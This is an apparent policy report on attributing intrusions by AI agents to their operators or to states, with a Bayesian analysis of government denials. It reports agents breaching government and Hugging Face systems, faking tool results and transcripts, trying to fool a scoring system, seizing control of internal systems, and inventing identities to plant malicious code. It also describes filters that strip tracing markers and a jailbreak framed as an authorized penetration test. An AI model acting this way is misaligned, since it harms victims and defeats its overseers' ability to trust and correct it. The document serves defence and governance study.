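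Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September, Australian time. He told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and that investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, began helping with a forensic investigation. Albanese initially mentioned Medicare and three other websites, but by early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites.

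A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in his place (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but he now thought it better to warn a victim with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion without OpenAI's e-mail. The operator's own disclosure was therefore the only means of detection that worked, and a dishonest operator could probably have concealed the intrusion.

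There is some evidence that OpenAI now responds faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run, and that it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend.

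### METR and Redwood as outside investigators

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the Hugging Face incident. They reached an agreement on 29 July. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

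The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The first set of transcripts was much smaller, and OpenAI provided more after the researchers noted gaps.

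OpenAI set the dates the researchers could study, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, how they worked together and whether the test encouraged the misbehaviour. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's investigation, its safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the claims in its technical report. They therefore did not test how OpenAI had matched its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, although the transcripts support the match. Hugging Face's records, some of which it recovered from an outside server the agents had used, are a better check of the match.

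The researchers also could not verify some things they wanted to know. OpenAI had shut down the main model, so they could not question it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. The agents had experimented with falsifying their own records because they wrongly expected the test's scoring system to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked tool results. The fakes the researchers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. By 19 July, agents had also gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to alter the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until 20 July. The researchers thought significant changes to the board were unlikely.

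Because there was so much text to read, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the intrusion. They described these agents as often unreliable and checked what they could by hand. A hostile government could easily attack an analysis done this way, even if its conclusions were sound.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive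 terms" and wanted the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and outsiders to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

To hide a government order, OpenAI would have had to forge instructions consistent with more than a thousand long records of agents reasoning about the same test. An inquiry into a suspected state operation would still need a way to check that the operator had not withheld other instructions.

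### Who acted and why

OpenAI and Hugging Face agreed by 21 July on who had carried out the intrusion. Both companies first described it as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. This correction changed the account of the motive but not the identification of the operator.

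*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) separates these two kinds of evidence in a study of several AI incidents. Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed four of them from its own hacking exercises. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did, and they reached real systems. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

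Anthropic ran the exercises, so it could identify its own models as the intruders. Why the models intruded is harder to establish. A model that has been told it is offline may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. It may also see signs that the server is real and continue anyway. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary, Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean reading the evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness" to mean persisting despite likely harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat these labels as patterns of behaviour. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only that its written reasoning contained the statement.

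A victim's government needs to know who operated the agent and whether anyone ordered it to attack. If the exercise's instructions show that nobody did, the government does not have to decide whether the model was confused or reckless. That distinction matters more for preventing a repeat and for deciding how much blame the company deserves.

Sometimes the operator is part of a government. Between 25 and 28 July the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models with internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that the Institute had not authorised. Some agents invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. He refused it, but he could not have told them from a company's agents. Nobody in the British government had ordered this, but a state was still behind the incident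 because it was operating the agents.

### The outages of November

Microsoft's e-mail service failed on 12 November, and more outages followed over the next five days. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* and the news site Protos (2026) collected explanations for them.

| Date | What failed | Explanation from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft e-mail and Teams, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden defect overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
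| 13 November | US air traffic, with about 12,500 flights cancelled | A data overload and instability set off by a new router |
| 16 November | Services at the bank JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | "Temporary degradation" during routine maintenance |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated action by a state. He blamed the number of institutions patching and upgrading old systems. President Trump said, "It's fine." Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, claimed "98% certainty" that there had been no cyberattack. The press accounts give no basis for Mullin's figure, and it is unclear whether he meant one outage or all of them.

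Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that his department's new AI tool had played no part in the air traffic failure. Four days after the failure, he also said that the root cause was still unclear. Marcus Rogers, who directs a forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies that did not know the cause could be sure it was not an attack. The companies might have had some evidence against one. For example, an engineer who sees a server fail under load and restores it by removing a faulty update has some evidence against an intruder, even before learning why the update was faulty. But the companies published too little for outsiders to judge whether they had such evidence.

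One reason for suspicion was an FBI warning, issued on the day of the air traffic failure, that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX, an openly available system of AI agents, to automate intrusions since at least August. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent behind the outages very unlikely but could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency.

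Marlin's claim depends on how common such failures are. If outages are independent of one another and the country normally has one major outage a week, a week with six or more should come about once in 32 years. If it normally has two, such a week should come about once every 14 months. Neither Marlin nor the officials gave a normal rate. The count is also uncertain because reporters look harder for new failures once there is a story. Protos included an outage of about an hour on the National Weather Service's website.

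Several outages can have the same cause even if no single party is responsible for them all. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI was finding security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to patch many systems at once, which put them under great strain. His argument fits fairly well with Clayton's explanation. It would make AI part of the cause even if no AI agent had entered any of the networks, but neither man showed that the explanation applied to each failure.

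At Hugging Face, two companies had compared separate records and found the same credentials in both. In November, most of the organisations were explaining failures in their own systems, and each had an interest in a harmless explanation. So did the government, since Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. These interests help to explain why the denials, which may still have been true, did not settle the matter even among American politicians. A Republican senator quoted by Protos said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was the greatest one in history. Other Republicans demanded briefings from the administration, and Rogers called for a vigorous investigation.

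### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had created a body for investigations of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from government agencies and private companies. Like the NTSB, it reviewed serious incidents so that others could learn from them, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. It resembled the National Cyber Safety Board that Rosenzweig and Shackelford had proposed.

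The board's review of a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service shows what the board could add to a company's own explanation. Hackers whom the board linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' e-mails. Microsoft published a likely account of how they had obtained the key. It later told the board that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, but neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

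In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the board and of the department's other advisory committees. The board had been examining the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telecommunications companies, and the dismissals left nobody to finish the review.

In November 2026, responsibility for finding out what had happened was divided. The FBI could investigate a suspected crime, the aviation authorities could examine their own router, and Congress could ask for briefings. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan could each decide how much to publish. Someone would have to compare the technical records from all of them to answer Lin's question about a common agent.

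## AI developers and compute providers as sources of evidence

When an AI agent enters a network, the victim can see what it does there but not whose agent it is. The company hosting the model can see which customer is using it, but usually can't see what the agent does to other people's computers. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records only because the same stolen credentials appeared in both. Researchers have proposed ways to make such matches deliberately, and lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report some incidents.

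### Who holds which records

An agent is a model combined with ordinary software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The software sends the model instructions and the information the agent has gathered so far. The model replies with the next action, such as opening a file. The software performs the action, adds the result to the next message and repeats the process.

In the port example, suppose the firm in country B rents its model from an AI developer. The agent's software runs on the firm's machines and the model runs on the developer's, so most of what the agent reads in the port's network reaches the developer's servers moments later. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the company hosting the model the vendor. The vendor can record what the customer sent, what the model returned, the time and the account.

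| Holder | What it can record | What its records would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The port | Connections, logins and files opened | Who was running the agent |
| The firm running the agent | The agent's instructions, tools and actions | Orders that someone gave in conversation |
| The AI developer or other model host | Messages to and from the model, with times and the account | What the software did with each reply |
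| A cloud host | The customer's payment details, rented machines and network connections | Usually, the messages to the model |
| The operator of the chips | Which customer used which machines, when and how heavily | What the model was doing |

No common rule governs how long companies keep these records. By default, OpenAI has kept messages from customers who build on its models for up to 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Cloud hosts need to keep billing records for years, but may hold detailed traffic logs only if the customer turns them on. In the port case, investigators reach their conclusion on day 36, so a vendor with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the first messages unless somebody had asked it to preserve them. The EU AI Act requires logs of "high-risk" systems to be kept for at least six months, but a firm's internal testing agent would probably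 not count as one.

### Tracing an agent with a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive marker, which they call a canary, where an AI agent will read it. The agent's vendor can then search its logs for the marker. Only a registered authority, which might be the national CERT, could request a search.

Suppose the agent is still active when the port's staff notice it on day 4. The CERT first judges whether the operator is likely to be hiding. If not, one random string is enough, so the CERT puts a file called "berths-7f3a91c2" in a folder that the agent is about to search. It also sets an alarm to go off when anyone lists the folder's contents.

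At 14:02 the agent lists the folder, and its software passes the file name to the model. The CERT learns the time from the alarm but doesn't know whose model the agent uses, so it sends the string and the time to every participating vendor. Each vendor searches only the sessions active around 14:02, and one finds the string in a session on the firm's account. That vendor can warn the firm, stop the session or, if the law allows, give the account details to the CERT. A and B might then learn about the firm on day 4 or 5 instead of day 15.

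The CERT could also search for text the agent has already read, if it is long enough to be unique in that period. This would let the CERT trace an agent that had left the port, provided the vendor still had the relevant logs.

An operator who expects this can put another program in front of the model to filter or reword everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues respond with markers that the agent needs for its task, such as file names, which an intruder has to read to find its way around a network. A marker can also be a pattern of meaning, such as a caller's habit of returning to one subject, which may survive rewording.

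In the chat tests, the authority chose 20 such patterns at random from a list of 31, and the vendor declared a match if it found at least 7. The operator might know the list but not the choice. To escape, its filter must remove at least 14 of the 20. If it always removes the same *s* patterns from the list, the chance that it escapes is

P(escape) = Σ C(*s*, *j*) × C(31 − *s*, 20 − *j*) / C(31, 20), summed over *j* from 14 to 20,

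where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Removing 15 patterns gives a chance of about 0.15%, and removing 20 gives about 32%. The operator can be certain of escaping only by removing 25 of the 31, which might leave the agent unable to follow the conversation. The calculation assumes that the vendor detects every pattern that remains.

### How well it worked

The team tested chats and forum threads, web pages, and hacking challenges. A small model wrote the conversations from 42 scenarios, half harmless and half malicious. The web pages came from a sample of 10,000 real ones. In the hacking challenges, an agent tried to recover hidden codes from 15 deliberately insecure websites.

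| Setting and matching rule | Detected, ordinary agent | Detected, input reworded to evade tracing | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: one random string | About 100% | About 21% | About 0% with an ordinary agent |
| Chat: 7 of 20 patterns | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages: 3 of 5 layout patterns | About 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking: 1 of 5 layout patterns | 100% | 100% | Close to 0% |

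Random strings work very well against an agent whose operator is not hiding, as in the port's case. A long string is also very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by chance.

False matches matter more when the vendor has to search for patterns. If 100,000 sessions were active in the search window, a false-match rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 innocent matches. Even finding no false matches in 7,000 pages is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 2,300, or about 43 in 100,000. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor rank the matches and review a short list by hand. That is adequate for a warning, but it would be weak evidence for a public accusation if several accounts had almost equal scores.

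The hacking tests also measured how much evasion impairs the operator's agent. When a filter with knowledge of the random markers tried to remove them, the agent's success rate fell from 51% (23 of 45 attempts) to 9% (4 of 45). Even then, markers in file names reached the model 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those in hidden form fields. These results support putting markers in material the agent needs. But the agent and the filter were both small models, and a more capable filter might remove the markers without reducing the agent's success as much.

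The work of searching depended on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching text in the numerical form that models use was about twice as fast as searching characters. A large vendor could divide the work among many machines, but it may have millions of sessions running at once, far more than the team tested. The experiments also did not fully test planting markers in advance for an agent whose next move is uncertain.

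### What the protocol takes for granted

The protocol assumes that the agent uses a vendor's model, that the vendor searches honestly and does not warn the operator, and that the authority is entitled to ask. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy when the vendor and the authority are in different countries. A vendor in B would have to recognise A's CERT as an authority, and B's law might forbid the vendor to disclose a customer's details. B's government might also object because A could use the same procedure to find accounts behind B's intelligence operations.

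An authority could also misuse the procedure. It could plant a marker on a web page about a banned protest, then ask vendors which accounts had agents reading the page. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate requests and keep them open to audit, but an audit would protect dissidents only if the auditor were independent of the government making the request.

A successful trace leads to an account, which may not belong to the culprit. A thief might have stolen the customer's access key, or a web page might have contained hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The logs could help distinguish these cases because they include the instructions that the firm's software sent to the model.

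### Identifiers, signed logs and customer checks

A victim would not need a marker if the agent carried a reliable identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, to link its actions to the agent, its user, its developer and the company deploying it. One account can run many agents at once, so *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each running instance its own identifier. That identifier could come with a description of the system, safety certificates or a link to earlier incidents.

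Rival countries might distrust a central register of agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors identifiers that cryptography makes unique without a central provider. But a unique identifier does not by itself reveal who owns the agent, so someone trustworthy would still have to link it to the firm in B.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the access tokens and keys agents already use for online services could help with attribution, but warns that attackers could steal agents' identifiers. At the port, the agent logged in with a reused staff password, so the login record would point to an employee. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described agent identity systems as in early development and said it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

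Signed logs are more useful for reconstructing what happened. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for tamper-evident records that link every significant action to a verified agent, and for a named person accountable for that agent. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match. The firm could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again, so it would need to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the firm.

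Compute providers can also check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. Such a check could connect a rented machine to a real company even if the agent had no identifier. But it would probably not stop an intelligence service from renting machines through a front company with genuine documents.

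| Method | What A could learn | Main weakness in the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Marker tracing | Which account the agent used | The vendor must cooperate and still have the logs |
| Agent identifier | Which agent entered, and perhaps its operator | The agent may not show it, or may show a stolen one |
| Signed log | What the agent did, and in what order | The firm may refuse to share it or may have recorded false entries |
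| Customer check | Who rented the machines | The customer may be acting for someone else |

A would get the most from combining these kinds of evidence. A marker could lead to the account, a customer check could confirm which firm was behind it, and the firm's signed log could then help explain why its agent was in the port.

### Models on private hardware

Anyone who has a copy of a model and enough chips can run it without a vendor. No outside company then has the messages sent to the model or a customer account for the operator, so marker tracing fails even if the agent reads every marker. The operator can also leave out identifiers and delete its own logs. If the operator rents the chips, the cloud host at least knows its customer, but there may be no compute provider to ask if the operator owns them.

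Chocron and colleagues argue that this affects fewer serious attacks than one might expect, because attackers want the most capable models, which are often available only from vendors. They cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. They also cite a lone attacker who reportedly used Claude Code and an OpenAI model against Mexican government bodies.

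Those cases show that some capable attackers accept the risk of leaving records with a vendor, but not how many avoid it. Vendors can discover misuse of their own services much more easily than attacks that use a model run elsewhere, so the known cases over-represent attackers who use vendors' services. An intelligence service has good reason to run its own model if that model is good enough for the job.

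Private hardware also has ordinary uses. Hugging Face, for example, used it to analyze the intrusion it suffered. So if every participating vendor in the port case reported no match, A could not conclude that a government was hiding something or that the intruder was human.

AI developers are a special case because they run their own models on machines they control, so the company that holds the records also operates the models.

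### What the law requires companies to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate duty for high-risk systems takes effect later and has fixed deadlines.

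California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
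- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The reporting duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold.

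The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

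China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, have much shorter deadlines. They cover serious incidents on networks in China and are not specific to AI. If the firm were Chinese and its agent had harmed only a foreign port, the firm might argue that its own network had suffered no incident.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would a foreign victim or government be told? |
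|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Perhaps EU governments; no duty to tell others |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (due later) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authorities in the EU country where the incident happened | Yes, that country's authorities, even if the company is foreign |
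| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if urgent | No duty; officials may inform state bodies and the federal government |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority if urgent | No duty; the office may inform "other governmental entities" |
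| Chinese incident rules | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Chinese authorities | No duty |

The reporting duties in the American laws and the EU's duty for general-purpose models mainly concern severe harm. The agent at the port only scanned the network and copied some files, so the developer would probably not have to report it under either. The same is probably true of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

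News of a more serious incident might still take a long time to reach the victim. If an American developer reported one to New York, the state office could decide to tell the federal government, which could then decide to tell the victim's government. The New York State Senate text does not define "other governmental entities", so it is unclear whether the office could inform a foreign government directly. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a foreign victim could not use those laws to obtain one.

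### When the witness is also a suspect

Chocron and colleagues expect vendors to be honest because a false answer could damage their reputation and lead to legal trouble. This is reasonable when a small customer's agent caused the harm, since the vendor loses little by identifying the customer. It is less safe to assume when the customer is large, or when the model ignored sensible instructions and the vendor might be to blame. If the agent came from the vendor's own test, the vendor would be searching for evidence against itself.

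The RAISE Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer could fairly blame a customer who had ordered an attack. But if only the developer has the full session log, the customer may struggle to rebut a selective account of it.

One possible remedy is to penalize developers that fail to report. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so the first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. The damage to the developer's reputation from being caught would probably matter more than the fine.

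SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers. An employee might know that the company had deleted logs or left a session out of its search. However, these protections cover reports of catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 itself, so an employee who exposed a concealed but minor intrusion at a foreign port might not qualify.

Outside investigators can reduce reliance on the developer's word, but METR and Redwood still relied on OpenAI for their data. The arrangement would be stronger if the developer preserved its logs and sent their hashes to an outsider as soon as a victim complained. An investigator chosen by both the developer and the victim could then search the logs on the developer's machines, without taking away copies of other customers' messages.

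An authority could also test vendors before a crisis. It could rent an account under another name, use it to have its own agent read a marker, and then ask the vendor to find the marker. A vendor that repeatedly failed would be either careless or dishonest, but one that wanted to protect a single important customer could still pass every test.

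## Whether a rival would believe that no state was responsible

In the port example, the AI agent strayed by accident and B's government had nothing to do with it. A's ministers would not know that, and during a crisis they might refuse to believe it.

In a harder case, countries A and B have both sent warships to an island that each claims. One night an AI agent run by a software company in B shuts down the network of a hospital group in A. The hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away. By morning A's investigators have traced the agent to the company, and B's foreign minister says the agent acted on its own and nobody ordered the attack.

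Two researchers described this problem to Channel 4 News around the time of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI said the United States and China needed a way to convince each other that an agent had acted autonomously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought such an incident would be more dangerous between countries with little trust in each other, because people would not know whether the model had gone wrong or someone had acted deliberately.

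### Why a denial proves little

If B ordered the attack, it would have good reason to give the same account. B loses nothing by doing so unless A can later prove the account false.

Suppose A initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that no state was involved, because the attack came during a standoff and helped B. An innocent B would certainly deny ordering it. A guilty B would deny it half the time, and otherwise stay silent or hint at its responsibility to frighten A. In 1,000 such crises, B would be innocent in 100 and guilty in 900. A would hear 100 true denials and 450 false ones, so a denial would raise A's estimate that no state was involved only to 18%.

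B then gives the company's logs to an examiner whom both governments trust. The logs show an engineer starting a routine security test and the agent leaving it. There is a 90% chance that the logs would look like this if B's claim were true, and a 5% chance if it were false. The examiner would find such logs after 90 of the 100 true denials and about 22 of the 450 false ones, which raises A's belief to 80%. In odds, the calculation is

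1/9 × (1 ÷ 0.5) × (0.9 ÷ 0.05) = 1/9 × 2 × 18 = 4, or 80%.

One in five governments that reached this point would still be guilty. Sharing the logs is also risky for an innocent B. In one case out of ten, its logs would look wrong, perhaps because the company kept poor records, and A's belief that B was innocent would fall to about 2%.

The result depends heavily on what A believed at the start.

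| A's belief before the denial | After the denial | After the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 18% | 80% |
| 30% | 46% | 94% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% |

### Where the starting belief comes from

*Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) proposes estimating how likely a government is to use private hackers before looking at the forensic evidence. Investigators usually consider means and motive, but many governments have both, so Canfil would also ask about opportunity. In his model, a government's support for hackers depends on whether they share its goals, how much help they need to reach the target, and how the potential gain compares with the consequences of being caught. The more help the government gives, the more easily a victim can link it to the attack. Canfil concludes that using private hackers makes sense for governments in fewer situations than most people assume, so some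 denials that look merely plausible are probably true.

AI agents weaken that conclusion. A government that uses human hackers has to find skilled people who sympathize with it, or bribe or threaten those who don't. To use an AI agent, it needs only to have access to a capable AI model and give it an instruction. A secret sponsor in B could therefore leave much less evidence of its support than Canfil's model predicts.

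Recent cases would also make A suspicious. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a scanning platform and a traffic relay that the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group behind them worked for a Chinese technology company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. If the company in B had government contracts, A's ministers would probably think of cases like this one.

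China's reaction to OpenAI's accidents is more encouraging. 杨's *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, called the Hugging Face intrusion a cyberattack "with no human direction". ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Chinese science ministry newspaper making the same point. The newspaper relied heavily on reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, who had also published them in Chinese. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* reports that China's Ministry of State Security also treated another incident as a failure of AI safety. In that incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German programmers' wiki to swap messages.

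These were easy cases, though, because the victims were American and German and the explanation embarrassed an American company. Chinese officials might have been much less willing to accept such an explanation if the agents had shut down hospitals in Shanghai.

### If someone could forge the logs

The 5% figure assumes that a guilty B could rarely produce innocent-looking logs. If forgery were easier, A would find the logs much less persuasive.

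| Chance that the logs look innocent although B ordered the attack | A's belief after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 18% |

In the last row a guilty B's logs look innocent as often as a truthful one's, so A learns nothing from them.

B might not need to alter the logs. In July 2026 an attacker used up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee writes that the attacker got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an "authorized penetration test". Unaltered logs of that attack could contain instructions for a security test, written by someone who knew that the description was false. An examiner would need evidence from outside the session, such as a contract with the supposed client or the engineer's earlier messages.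 If a separate AI vendor hosted the model, the vendor's copy of the session could reveal later changes to the company's logs, but it would contain the same false description.

Agents can also corrupt an innocent company's logs. According to ChinaTalk, METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face case were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. If such tampering reduced the chance that logs look clean when the claim is true from 90% to 50%, A would be 69% confident in the claim after seeing clean logs, instead of 80%. More innocent governments would also have logs that looked suspicious.

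### What would make the claim costly or checkable

B could try to reassure A by giving notice before A accuses it, shutting the system down, admitting inspectors or paying compensation. Each of these should reassure A only to the extent that an innocent government is more likely to do it than a guilty one.

**Notice before accusation.** A guilty government would often prefer to wait and see whether A could trace the attack, and an early warning gives up that chance. The Ministry of State Security has complained that the companies involved in the wiki incident noticed the agents' activity within weeks but did not promptly disclose it, which suggests that China would hold a delay against a foreign company. But B can't warn A about something it has not discovered, and the hospitals would notice the failure within minutes. A guilty B could also prepare a warning in advance and send it as the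 attack began.

Regular notices about small accidents would be harder to fake. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for a common record of failures and near misses that companies and countries could compare. It would cover what the agent was supposed to do, which limit it crossed, how its operator stopped it and what harm followed. If B had been sending such records for two years, A would have some idea of how often B's agents crossed their limits. B could still hide a deliberate attack among the accidents, but it would have to start preparing long before the crisis.

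**Shutting the system down.** B could order the company to stop the agent and all others running on the same model. This could be expensive for the company and inconvenient for any ministry that used the model. But a guilty B would lose little by stopping an agent that had already finished its task, and A could not check for copies on hidden machines. Shutting down the model can also destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had shut down the main model before METR could question it. B would do better to disconnect the agents from the internet and preserve everything for the examiner.

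**Access for inspectors.** Inspectors could question the company's staff as well as read its files. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a proposal for legislative oversight, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that a written notice is easy to fabricate, whereas false testimony is hard to keep consistent through repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this in secret oversight work. Still, inspectors could interview the company's engineers separately about who started the agent, who chose its settings and whether anyone outside the company had asked for the test.

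Suppose 60% of innocent governments would admit inspectors, but only 10% of guilty ones would. If B agreed to admit inspectors after its denial, A's belief that B was innocent would rise from 18% to 57% before the inspectors had found anything. If B refused, that belief would fall to 9%.

The main objection is that many innocent governments would also refuse. B may have had no part in the attack but still have military secrets at the company. The inspectors would also struggle to find an order that an intelligence officer gave in person.

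Foreign inspectors would find it harder to get access in some countries than in others. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that many Chinese AI laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. One of them, Z.ai, took down a public list of software weaknesses its model had found and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Inspectors would start with less public information about such a laboratory than METR had about OpenAI.

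B could offer to pay for the hospitals' losses, much as Russia paid £65,000 after the Dogger Bank inquiry. A large payment would make a false claim of accident more expensive, but a guilty B might consider it a fair price for weakening A during the standoff. An innocent B might refuse to pay because the payment would look like a confession, or because it did not want to pay for every mistake by a private company. B could offer the money without admitting that it ordered anything, but that would make the offer easier for a guilty government as well as an innocent one.

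A should not multiply the odds as if each gesture were independent evidence, because a government that had planned a deception might prepare the warning, the shutdown and the payment together.

A and B would also have little time to negotiate any of this once the hospitals had failed. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively if a rogue AI agent had caused the attack. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* found that, without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. A and B could save some of that time by agreeing beforehand on an examiner and on which logs companies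 must preserve.

### The AI as an excuse

If governments learn that "the AI did it" sometimes works, guilty ones will say it more often. Suppose every guilty government made the claim, rather than half of them. A would then learn nothing from the claim, and its belief would stay at 10%. The same checked logs would raise that belief to 67% instead of 80%. Each genuine accident would also make the next false claim more believable.

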